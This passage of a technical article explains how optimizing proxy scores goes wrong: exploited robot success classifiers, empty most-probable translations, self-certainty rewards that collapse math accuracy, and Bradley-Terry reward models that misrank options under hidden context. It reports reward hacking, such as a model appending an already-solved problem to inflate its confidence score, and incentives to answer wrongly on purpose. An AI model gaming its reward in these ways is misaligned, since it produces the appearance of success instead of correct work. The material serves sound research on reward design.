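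False negatives are usually less harmful than false positives. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) compared random errors of each kind and found that false positives hurt learning much more. An agent can still learn if some of its successes go unrewarded, but a false positive rewards the wrong behavior.

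The damage also depends on whether the policy can find the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this for language models trained with automatic answer checkers. When a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "python," the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. An error that occurred only half the time did not cause such a drop, because exploiting it yielded too little reward.

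### Retraining on the policy's own states

Designers can prevent some false positives before training. *PAKT* (2026) trains its classifier on near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. *VLAW* (2026) accepts a success only when the model's probability of answering "yes" exceeds 0.8, a more conservative test than asking for a yes-or-no answer. Neither method can cover every state that a policy will discover.

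In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a person labels a modest number of states during training. These labels correct the classifier where the policy is exploiting it. They also preserve the score's meaning, because a successful state still counts as a success.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) introduces VICE, a method that needs no such labels. It trains a classifier on examples of success and repeatedly adds states from the current policy as negative examples. If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, the next round of training lowers its score. VICE clearly outperformed a classifier trained once on successes and random behavior. It also outperformed a reward that exactly detected success, which suggests that the exact reward was given too rarely to guide learning.

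But in VICE, the score measures how common a state is among the positive examples compared with the policy's behavior, as in GAIL. Once the policy succeeds, its successful states appear among the negative examples as well as the positive ones. If they are equally common in both, even a perfect classifier gives them 0.5. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, offers VICE with log p as the reward, where p is the classifier's score. At p = 0.5, each step gives a reward of −0.69, so if episodes vary in length, the agent can again gain by ending them early.

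Another remedy changes how the agent uses the score. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed recursive classification in 2021. Their classifier predicts whether the agent will later reach a successful state, and it learns partly from its own prediction at the next step. The agent picks the action with the highest prediction and never adds predictions up, so the predictions serve as Q-values for reaching success. The agent therefore has no reason to wait at Door, as it would if it collected the predictions as rewards at every step.

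## What happens when a model maximizes its own probability or confidence?

The probability that a language model gives to a text measures only how expected the text is, not how good it is, whereas a success classifier at least estimates success. A program that searches for the most probable text can therefore return something useless, and a model trained to be more confident can become fully confident in wrong answers.

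A language model writes token by token, and the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

ln P(y|x) = ln P(y₁|x) + ln P(y₂|x, y₁) + …

Here x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens. None of these terms can be positive, so adding a token can never raise a text's probability. This biases a search for the highest total toward short texts, much as a negative reward at every step encourages an agent to stop early.

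### The most probable translation

Translation programs usually use beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search to find out what it misses. Their program drops a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. Adding tokens can't raise a partial translation's probability, so the program never drops the most probable translation.

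They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to an empty translation. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Ordinary translation programs worked well only because their searches often failed to find the most probable output.

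Less extreme searches show the same tendency. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports an English-German system whose BLEU score peaked when the search kept 10 partial translations at a time. When it kept more, the final translations became too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable translations of one sentence, with the empty translation first and the best one last.

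Ruling out very short translations helped little. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still less than half as long. Dividing the log-probability by the length restored normal lengths, but on the sentences where the slower exact search finished, it scored 36.4 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for plain beam search. Exact search did best, at 37.9, when it had to match the length of the human translation. Probability was thus a reasonable guide only among translations of equal length.

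A perfect model could have the same problem. Suppose a translator can render each of 20 words in a sentence in two equally good ways. The sentence has 2²⁰, or about a million, good translations, each with a probability of about one in a million. If one in 100,000 sentences in the training data is mistakenly paired with an empty translation, an exact model of those data gives the empty translation ten times the probability of any good one. Estimation error probably also contributed, because a stronger model gave the empty translation the highest probability half as often, for 25.8 percent of sentences.

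### Why the most probable text is unusual

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). Each sequence with exactly 10 tails is about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion of them, and together they have a probability of 13 percent. The number of tails falls between 5 and 15 about 94 percent of the time, so someone who saw 100 heads would have good reason to doubt that the coin lands heads only 90 percent of the time.

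The most probable continuation of a story resembles the 100 heads. Human writing mixes expected words with occasional surprises. Each surprise lowers the text's probability, but long texts without any are rare. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues reported that when a program searches for highly probable continuations, the text tends to be bland and repetitive. Repetition scores well because a phrase becomes easier to predict once it has appeared several times.

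The most probable outcome also depends on how one groups the outcomes. The most probable sequence of flips has no tails, but the most probable number of tails is 10. Translation programs can apply this through minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many translations and chooses the one most similar, on average, to the rest. This method uses probabilities as weights in an average, which is their proper role. It doesn't choose an empty translation, because an empty translation has no words in common with the others.

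### Rewards for confidence

Reinforcement learning on math problems normally needs correct answers, which are expensive to collect. Several methods instead reward a model for its own confidence, on the assumption that confident answers are more often right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and found that they failed in different ways.

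| Reward for a solution | How to calculate it | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token predictions from a uniform guess | Slow decline |
| Token entropy | Minus the average entropy of those predictions | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | Average of ln P over the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short answers |
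| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among several attempts, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens in which token v has probability p(v), the entropy and the self-certainty of one prediction are:

- entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)
- self-certainty = −(1/|V|) Σ ln(|V| p(v))

Entropy and self-certainty are both calculated without using the correct answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a uniform guess has an entropy of 1.39 and a self-certainty of 0. A prediction of 97 percent for one token and 1 percent for each of the others has an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Entropy can't fall below 0, but self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens approach 0.

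Rewarding a model for the total probability of its answer favors short answers, because each added token lowers the total. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.35, so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 scores higher. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this bias but rewards repetition. If the model adds 90 repeated tokens to the ten-token answer, each with a probability of 0.999, the average log-probability rises from −0.105 to −0.011.

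In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that answers quickly shrank when the reward was the raw log-probability and grew too long when it was the average log-probability. With an entropy reward, their smallest model ended up writing the same character in response to every prompt.

### Sharpening what the model already prefers

Majority voting avoids most of these problems because it groups solutions by their final answers, however long they are. It also has the simplest mathematics. Suppose the most common answer has a share p of the attempts. Under the usual RLHF objective with penalty weight β, the best policy multiplies the probability of every solution with that answer by e^(1/β) and rescales, so the new share is

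p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the most common answer's share rises from 40 percent to 64 percent. If each new policy serves as the reference for the next round, the share rises to 83 percent and then 93 percent. He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100 percent as long as the same answer remains the most common and each update increases its share.

If the model's most common answer to a problem is correct, training raises accuracy on that problem from 40 percent to nearly 100. If that answer is wrong and the correct one starts with a probability of 30 percent, three rounds of training reduce the correct answer's probability to about 3 percent. A model whose most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems can therefore reach 60 percent accuracy, the same as taking a majority vote on each problem without training.

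Experiments on single problems fit this account. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already favored, whether right or wrong. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

The formula, however, treats problems separately and predicts that accuracy levels off. In real training, the problems share one network, so a change made for one affects the others. This can help. In another experiment, training on problems where the most confident solution was usually wrong corrected the answers to two problems outside the training set. It can also do serious harm, because a model that gave the same answer to every problem would win every majority vote.

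Training on self-certainty can even lead a model to an answer that it hardly ever gave before. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model first writes B, C or W, with probabilities of 80, 19 and 1 percent, and only C is correct. It then writes a second token. It is least certain about this token after B and most certain after W. Training on self-certainty moves probability from B to C at first, but eventually moves nearly all of it to W. The chance of a correct response rises from 19 percent to about 52 percent and then falls toward zero, while self-certainty keeps rising. Every score in the example is exact, so the fall is not caused by errors in the scores.

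### Early gains and later collapse

Self-certainty became popular because of the results of INTUITOR, Zhao and colleagues' method. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for training on correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while training on correct math answers gave no improvement.

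These runs lasted only 58 updates, and the method was fragile. With larger models, the original settings caused a collapse at the start of training. The researchers prevented this by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more solutions per problem.

In one of two failed variants they also tested, a frozen copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append an easy problem that it had already solved, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. Letting the scorer change along with the model prevented this exploit in their test.

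The other variant optimized self-certainty directly, as a training loss, and its accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. INTUITOR uses self-certainty only to determine which sampled solutions become more likely. Training directly on self-certainty instead adjusts the network to make each prediction more extreme, which doesn't require better solutions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, asked where the early gains come from. They trained several models with self-certainty, token entropy or average log-probability. With self-certainty, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH500 score rose from 52.4 percent to 58.3 percent after 20 updates, then fell to 45.4 percent after 80.

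The early improvement was mostly in formatting. Between the start and update 20, the number of answers in the wrong format fell from 67 to 3, but the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By update 40 it was 261, going by the detailed counts in the paper's table. (The paper gives 235, apparently because it swapped its totals for right and wrong answers at that point.)

Examples from a smaller model trained with the entropy reward show that growing confidence can improve answers at first and later cause errors. Before training, the model found the correct product of several sines, 9/256, but kept checking until it ran out of space. After 40 updates, it solved the same problem directly and stopped. After 80, while working on another problem, it simplified 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to −5x instead of −13x and finished without checking. Zhang and colleagues also found that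 words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during self-certainty training.

A model that already follows instructions has less to gain from self-certainty training. The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model got worse from the start, and its accuracy fell from 63.6 to 49.6 percent over 80 updates. A smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters and heavy training on mathematics, improved from 53.2 to 67.0 percent, as one would expect if its most probable answers were more often correct. But when Lu and colleagues trained what appears to be the same math-trained model, its accuracy on the training problems also declined after an early gain.

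Confidence and correctness diverged most clearly in their run with Qwen3-1.7B. Between updates 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4 percent to zero.

In one problem, the model has to add up all the divisors of 284 except 284 itself, then do the same with the result. The collapsed model calculated that 284 is 2 × 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It then checked the incomplete list several times and gave a wrong answer. This response had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for a correct response from earlier in training. It was also 3,641 tokens long, over the training limit of 3,072, so part of the drop to zero may come from solutions cut off by the limit.

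Using the score more weakly or coarsely didn't prevent the collapse. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the two most self-certain of eight solutions, accuracy peaked at 75.9 percent and ended at 6.1 percent. When they randomly ignored 40 percent of the solutions, accuracy ended at 15.1 percent. These were single runs, but He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after tuning the settings of all five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

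More selective methods keep their gains for longer. Lu and colleagues propose rewarding a solution only if it is more certain than most of the other solutions at nearly every level, from its most certain tokens to its least certain. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy across 12 benchmarks rose from 39.2 percent before training to 45.3 percent after 115 updates, with a peak of 46.6 percent.

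*Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines self-certainty with imitation of a small number of verified solutions. The model relies more on the verified solution when its own reasoning adds little to its confidence in its final answer. With limited supervision, this method averaged 54.1 percent accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 49.4 percent for INTUITOR and 47.8 percent for imitation alone. Human evaluators confirmed that reasoning that adds little confidence is often poorly grounded, but reasoning that adds more was not consistently better.

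Maximizing a model's own probability or confidence substitutes a different quantity for correctness. A more accurate score wouldn't fix this, because a computer already calculates self-certainty exactly. Self-certainty does have some value as an estimate of correctness. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, correct answers had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. That can be enough for choosing among finished answers, but training a model to maximize self-certainty changes that relationship.

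### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

The fault disappears if the reward is the probability the model assigns to a reference answer y* that someone else supplied. The model writes its reasoning c in response to a prompt x, and a program then calculates the reward, P(y*|x, c). Becoming more confident in a wrong answer now lowers the reward.

If the reward is the plain probability of the reference answer, the expected reward is the chance that the model gives exactly that answer after writing its reasoning. Maximizing it is therefore the same as maximizing the expected reward for correct answers, provided the checker accepts only that wording. The reward is also less noisy, because the program doesn't have to sample an answer and check whether it matches.

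Maximizing the logarithm of a probability is a different objective from maximizing the probability itself, as it is with a classifier's confidence. A model that maximizes the log probability of the correct answer avoids reasoning that occasionally gives that answer a probability near zero, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The plain probability is therefore the better match for short answers that are either right or wrong. The logarithm works better for long answers. A 100-token reference answer with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.85 makes the whole answer over 400 times as probable, but the total is still less than 1 in 10 million. The log-probability rises clearly, from −22.3 to −16.3.

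Comparing each solution with the others for the same problem, as INTUITOR does, only partly solves this. If four solutions give the reference answer probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, only the last is above average, so training discourages the third as well as the first two. If training uses the logarithms of these probabilities instead, the third and fourth are both above average.

RLPR (reinforcement learning with reference probability reward) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. This keeps long answers from getting tiny rewards, but the average can stay high even when the token that matters has a low probability. If nine tokens of routine wording each have a probability of 1 and the decisive number has a probability of 0.1, the average is 0.91.

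In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, RLPR reached an average accuracy of 54.9 percent with full supervision, compared with 50.7 for INTUITOR and 57.0 for ordinary rewards for correct answers. With limited supervision, all three were between 48.7 and 49.4 percent. Known answers thus helped when there were enough of them, though this comparison doesn't test probability against log-probability.

Ordinary text can also supply the reference. RLP rewards a model's reasoning according to how much it helps predict the next token of an existing document. The document fixes that token in advance, so the model can't earn the reward by making its own preferred token more likely.

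### Paying for confidence after the outcome

A designer may want a model to state how confident it is, and there is a way to reward this without encouraging overconfidence. Suppose the model gives an answer and states a confidence q, and a checker then records an outcome o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected score is highest only when q equals the true chance p of being right. The Brier score is one example:

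score = −(q − o)²

Its expected value is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Suppose a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, and its score is the negative squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The expected score is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by setting q = p. If its answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of −0.24, while stating 1 gives −0.40. If the reward were q itself, the same two statements would score 0.6 and 1, so the model would do best by always claiming certainty.

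A reward that depends on whether the answer is right can still encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model states its confidence q, then gains q if its answer is right and loses q if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is (2p − 1)q, so the model maximizes it by claiming certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong.

The log-probability of a reference answer is a strictly proper score, but the plain probability isn't. Suppose experts answer a question with A 60 percent of the time and B otherwise, and the reference is one expert's answer. Under the plain probability, a model that always predicts A scores 0.6 on average, while one that predicts the true 60-40 split scores 0.52. Under the logarithm, predicting the true split scores −0.67 on average, while a model that is certain of A gets an infinite penalty whenever the expert says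 B. A designer can use the probability to get the single most likely answer, but needs the logarithm to get an honest forecast.

A proper scoring rule alone does not reward the model for being right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a Brier score of 0, the same as a correct answer with a confidence of 1. A reward that adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score solves this. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that confidence honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

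The same correction can fail with a logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right has an expected total of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The model therefore scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose when its best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

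All of these scores work only if the model cannot set the outcome it is scored against. If a majority vote among the model's own attempts decides which answer counts as right, a model that always gives the same answer with full confidence gets a perfect score.

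## What happens when a ranking is optimized as a utility?

A score learned from comparisons, like a majority vote, measures how often an answer wins, not how much better it is. Optimizing this score as a utility may impose a large loss on some people to give a slightly larger group a small gain.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers fit such a score under the Bradley-Terry model. For each recorded comparison, training reduces the loss

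loss = −ln P(winner over loser) = ln(1 + e^−(s_winner − s_loser))

For a single pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability that one item wins equals its actual share of wins. The gap between the two scores is then the log-odds of that share.

Suppose raters compare medical answers. In one pair, the answers differ only by a spelling mistake, and 99 percent of raters choose the one without it. In another pair, one answer recommends a dangerous dose, but many raters don't notice, so only 70 percent choose the safe answer. The score gap is 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 0.85 for the dose. Under the usual RLHF objective with penalty weight β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the correctly spelled answer by 99 and the odds of the safe answer by only 2.3.

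The gap between two options' scores would measure their difference in utility if one person made all the comparisons and chose less reliably between options of similar utility, in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. When a developer pools comparisons from many people, disagreement among them looks the same as one person's unreliability.

### Sixty percent against forty

Suppose two groups rate options A and B from 0 to 1, and everyone always chooses the option they rate higher.

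| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 percent of people | 0 | 1 |
| Mean utility | 0.36 | 0.70 |

A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B, so its score is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. An optimizer that maximizes the score picks A, although B has almost twice the mean utility. More comparisons would only make the 60 percent estimate more precise, so the error comes from using the score in place of utility, not from estimation.

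No other way of fitting a score to these votes would reliably find the better option. The votes would be the same if the majority instead rated A 1 and B 0, and the minority rated A 0.5 and B 0.6. But A would then be the better choice, with a mean utility of 0.80 compared with 0.24 for B.

The scores also depend on which other options people compare. Suppose the developer adds an option C, which the majority rates 0.4 and the minority rates 0.9. Everyone prefers B to C, and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If people compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 70 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent. B's fitted score is now about 0.31 higher than A's.

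### Borda count and hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this happens in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the scoring model, such as who is choosing or what instructions they were following. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks options by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

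The proof uses the fact that the loss is lowest when each option's predicted wins against all opponents add up to its actual wins. An option's predicted total rises with its score, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

An option's Borda count can also be calculated by finding the share of options that each person rates below it, then averaging these shares over everyone. Each person contributes the option's position in their own ranking, whereas mean utility uses the ratings themselves.

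The two methods produce the same order if hidden context acts like random noise that has the same distribution for every option and is independent between options. They can differ when an option matters much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms students who need the money.

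Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores can rank options differently from mean utility even when a majority prefers the option with higher mean utility in every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example with three options, the majority could claim to prefer C to B. B would then win only 40 percent of its comparisons, and A, the majority's favorite, would have the highest score.

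The researchers tested the effect of hidden context using a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one scoring model on each half and a third on both, without labeling which criterion the raters had used. They then used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the model scored the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the answer the raters preferred.

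| Scoring model | Training data | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The last two rows show their proposed remedy, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. A jailbroken answer tends to have a wide range, because it is helpful but also harmful. The cautious score uses the bottom 1 percent of the range, so it penalizes answers on which the two kinds of judgment conflict. This roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard combined model, but slightly lowered helpfulness accuracy. The researchers only scored existing answers, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

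Predicting a separate range for each outcome also fails to show which people value which outcomes, as Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Suppose the first of two equal groups values outcomes 1 and 2, and the second values only outcome 3. Each outcome pleases half the people, so all three have the same predicted range. But a plan that leads to outcomes 1 and 2 benefits only the first group, while one that leads to 2 and 3 benefits both. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of reward functions or policies meant to include one suited to each group. Someone must then decide which to use for whom, or how to balance them.

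### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 3 means that the method may deliver only a third of the highest achievable average utility.

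They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−b(u(x) − u(y)))

where b measures how consistently people choose the option they like better. With b = 5, a person chooses correctly 62 percent of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and more than 99 percent of the time when they differ by 1.

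Such noise is informative, as Skalse and colleagues found for reward learning. In the example with A and B, the majority only slightly prefers A and now makes many mistakes, while the minority strongly prefers B and makes almost none. B therefore wins 62 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. With b = 20, people make fewer mistakes and A wins 53 percent.

The table gives the bounds for large b and unlimited data. In the last column, the new policy must stay within a set distance of a reference model, as in ordinary RLHF. The goal of Nash learning, explained below, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

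| Method | Distortion if the policy can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about b/2 | at least about b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about b, at most about b²/4 | can grow exponentially with b |
| Nash learning | about b/2 | about b/2 |

The exact form of b/2 is (b/2)(1 + e^−b)/(1 − e^−b), which is 2.53 for b = 5. The proof that no method can do better uses a population whose votes contain no information about which option is better. Suppose 4.8 percent of people give one special option a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The rest give the special option 0 and everything else 0.02. With b = 5, votes split evenly between every pair of options, although the special option has 2.53 times the average utility of any other. A utility gap of 1 is 50 times a gap of 0.02, but it shifts a person's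 choice probability only about 20 times as much.

RLHF can do much worse if it must stay near a reference model that differs from the source of the comparisons. The following example, adapted from the proof by Gölz and colleagues, has b = 5 and three answers:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97 percent of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3 percent of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
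| Chance of beating Z | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

If nearly all comparisons involve Z, Y gets a higher score than X, even though X's average utility is more than six times Y's and X would win 71 percent of direct comparisons with Y. This does no harm if the policy can switch to Z, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never writes Z and the policy has to stay close to the reference model, the policy can only choose between X and Y, and training leads it to choose Y.

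Distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed b if the developer doesn't choose the two answers in each pair independently. The same bounds apply to leaderboards that rank language models by Bradley-Terry scores. Gölz and colleagues are concerned about Chatbot Arena because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility real systems lose. The exponential bound relies on comparisons drawn from a very different distribution than the reference model's answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. With b = 10, Nash learning guarantees only a fifth of the best possible average utility.

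### Optimizing the preference probability

One repair is to maximize the probability of winning a comparison instead of its log-odds. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). Their general objective is

average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) − τ × distance from the reference model

where y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from a fixed opponent, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the log-odds as Ψ gives ordinary RLHF. Azar and colleagues instead use the probability itself, a method known as identity preference optimization (IPO).

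The difference is largest when people nearly always agree. Suppose τ is 1 and the reference model, which is also the opponent, writes two answers equally often. The table shows how many times as likely the preferred answer becomes under the best policy for each objective.

| Share of people who prefer it | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.6 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.6 |

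With log-odds, a unanimous preference overrides the penalty for leaving the reference model, however large τ is. This can easily happen by accident, because a dataset with only one comparison of a pair always records a unanimous preference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes how DPO can then overfit the data. IPO avoids this by giving each comparison a finite target. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it, the loss for a winning answer w and a losing answer l is

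(ln[π(w)π_ref(l) / (π(l)π_ref(w))] − 1/(2τ))²

This limits how far the ratio between two answers' probabilities can move, but, as *Preference as Reward* points out, it doesn't keep either probability close to its original value. Both answers could lose probability to a third, as in contrastive preference learning.

Limiting the reward doesn't recover how strongly people feel, either. If an answer's reward is its average chance of beating the reference model's answers, the reward is a Borda count weighted by how often the reference model writes each answer. It still favors A in the 60–40 example.

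### Measuring against a reference answer

Another repair keeps the Bradley-Terry score but transforms it before optimization. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. If the answer's score is r and the reference answer's score is r_ref, the transformed reward is

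u = ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)))

The transformed reward is the log-probability that the answer is good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With the original scores and a penalty weight of 1, training makes the second answer about 10 times as likely relative to the first. With the transformed reward, the factor is only 1.01, so training concentrates on improving poor answers.

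The transformation also gives a meaning to the sum of scores for different qualities. If the judgments are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that an answer is good on all of them. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of being good on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45 percent chance on one and 99 percent on the other. The original scores are log-odds, which add up to 4.39 for both answers, so the answers tie. The chance of being good on both qualities is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the second, so the more balanced answer scores higher after the transformation.

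In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than those trained on the original score at every distance from the starting model. They also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. When the researchers combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the sum of the transformed scores again did better than the best weighted sum of the original scores.

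The drawback is that the designer must choose a reference for every prompt. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained a model to estimate the score that would beat 85 percent of them. Without a reference for each prompt, the transformed score gave worse results than the original. Comparisons leave a constant in each prompt's scores undetermined. That constant doesn't affect ordinary RLHF, but it changes where the transformed curve flattens.

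The method also needs a separate scoring model for each quality, so the designer must know which question the raters were answering. It doesn't correct for hidden differences among the raters, because it keeps the order of the original scores within each prompt.

### Preferences that form a cycle

No set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Bradley-Terry fitting gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair when the actual split is two to one.

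Nash learning from human feedback drops the scores and treats preferences as a game between two policies, where a policy wins if its answer is preferred to the other's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can improve its chance of winning by changing its behavior, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any allowed opponent. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy writes each answer a third of the time.

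This property also explains the low distortion. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the allowed opponents, so the equilibrium policy must win at least half of its comparisons against that policy. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy with very low average utility could not do so under the noise they assume in people's choices. If people make no mistakes, the guarantee disappears. In the 60–40 example, A beats B 60 percent of the time, so the equilibrium policy always chooses A.

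Nash learning takes more work than fitting a score once, because the opponent changes during training and someone has to judge new pairs of answers. But the two approaches are closely related. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describe a result that IPO finds a Nash equilibrium if the comparisons come from the model being trained rather than from a fixed dataset.

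### Win rates within a group

Image generators trained with reinforcement learning show another way in which the size of score differences can mislead. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several images for the same prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Standardizing scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values as standardizing 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Training therefore reinforces a trivial difference as strongly as a large one.

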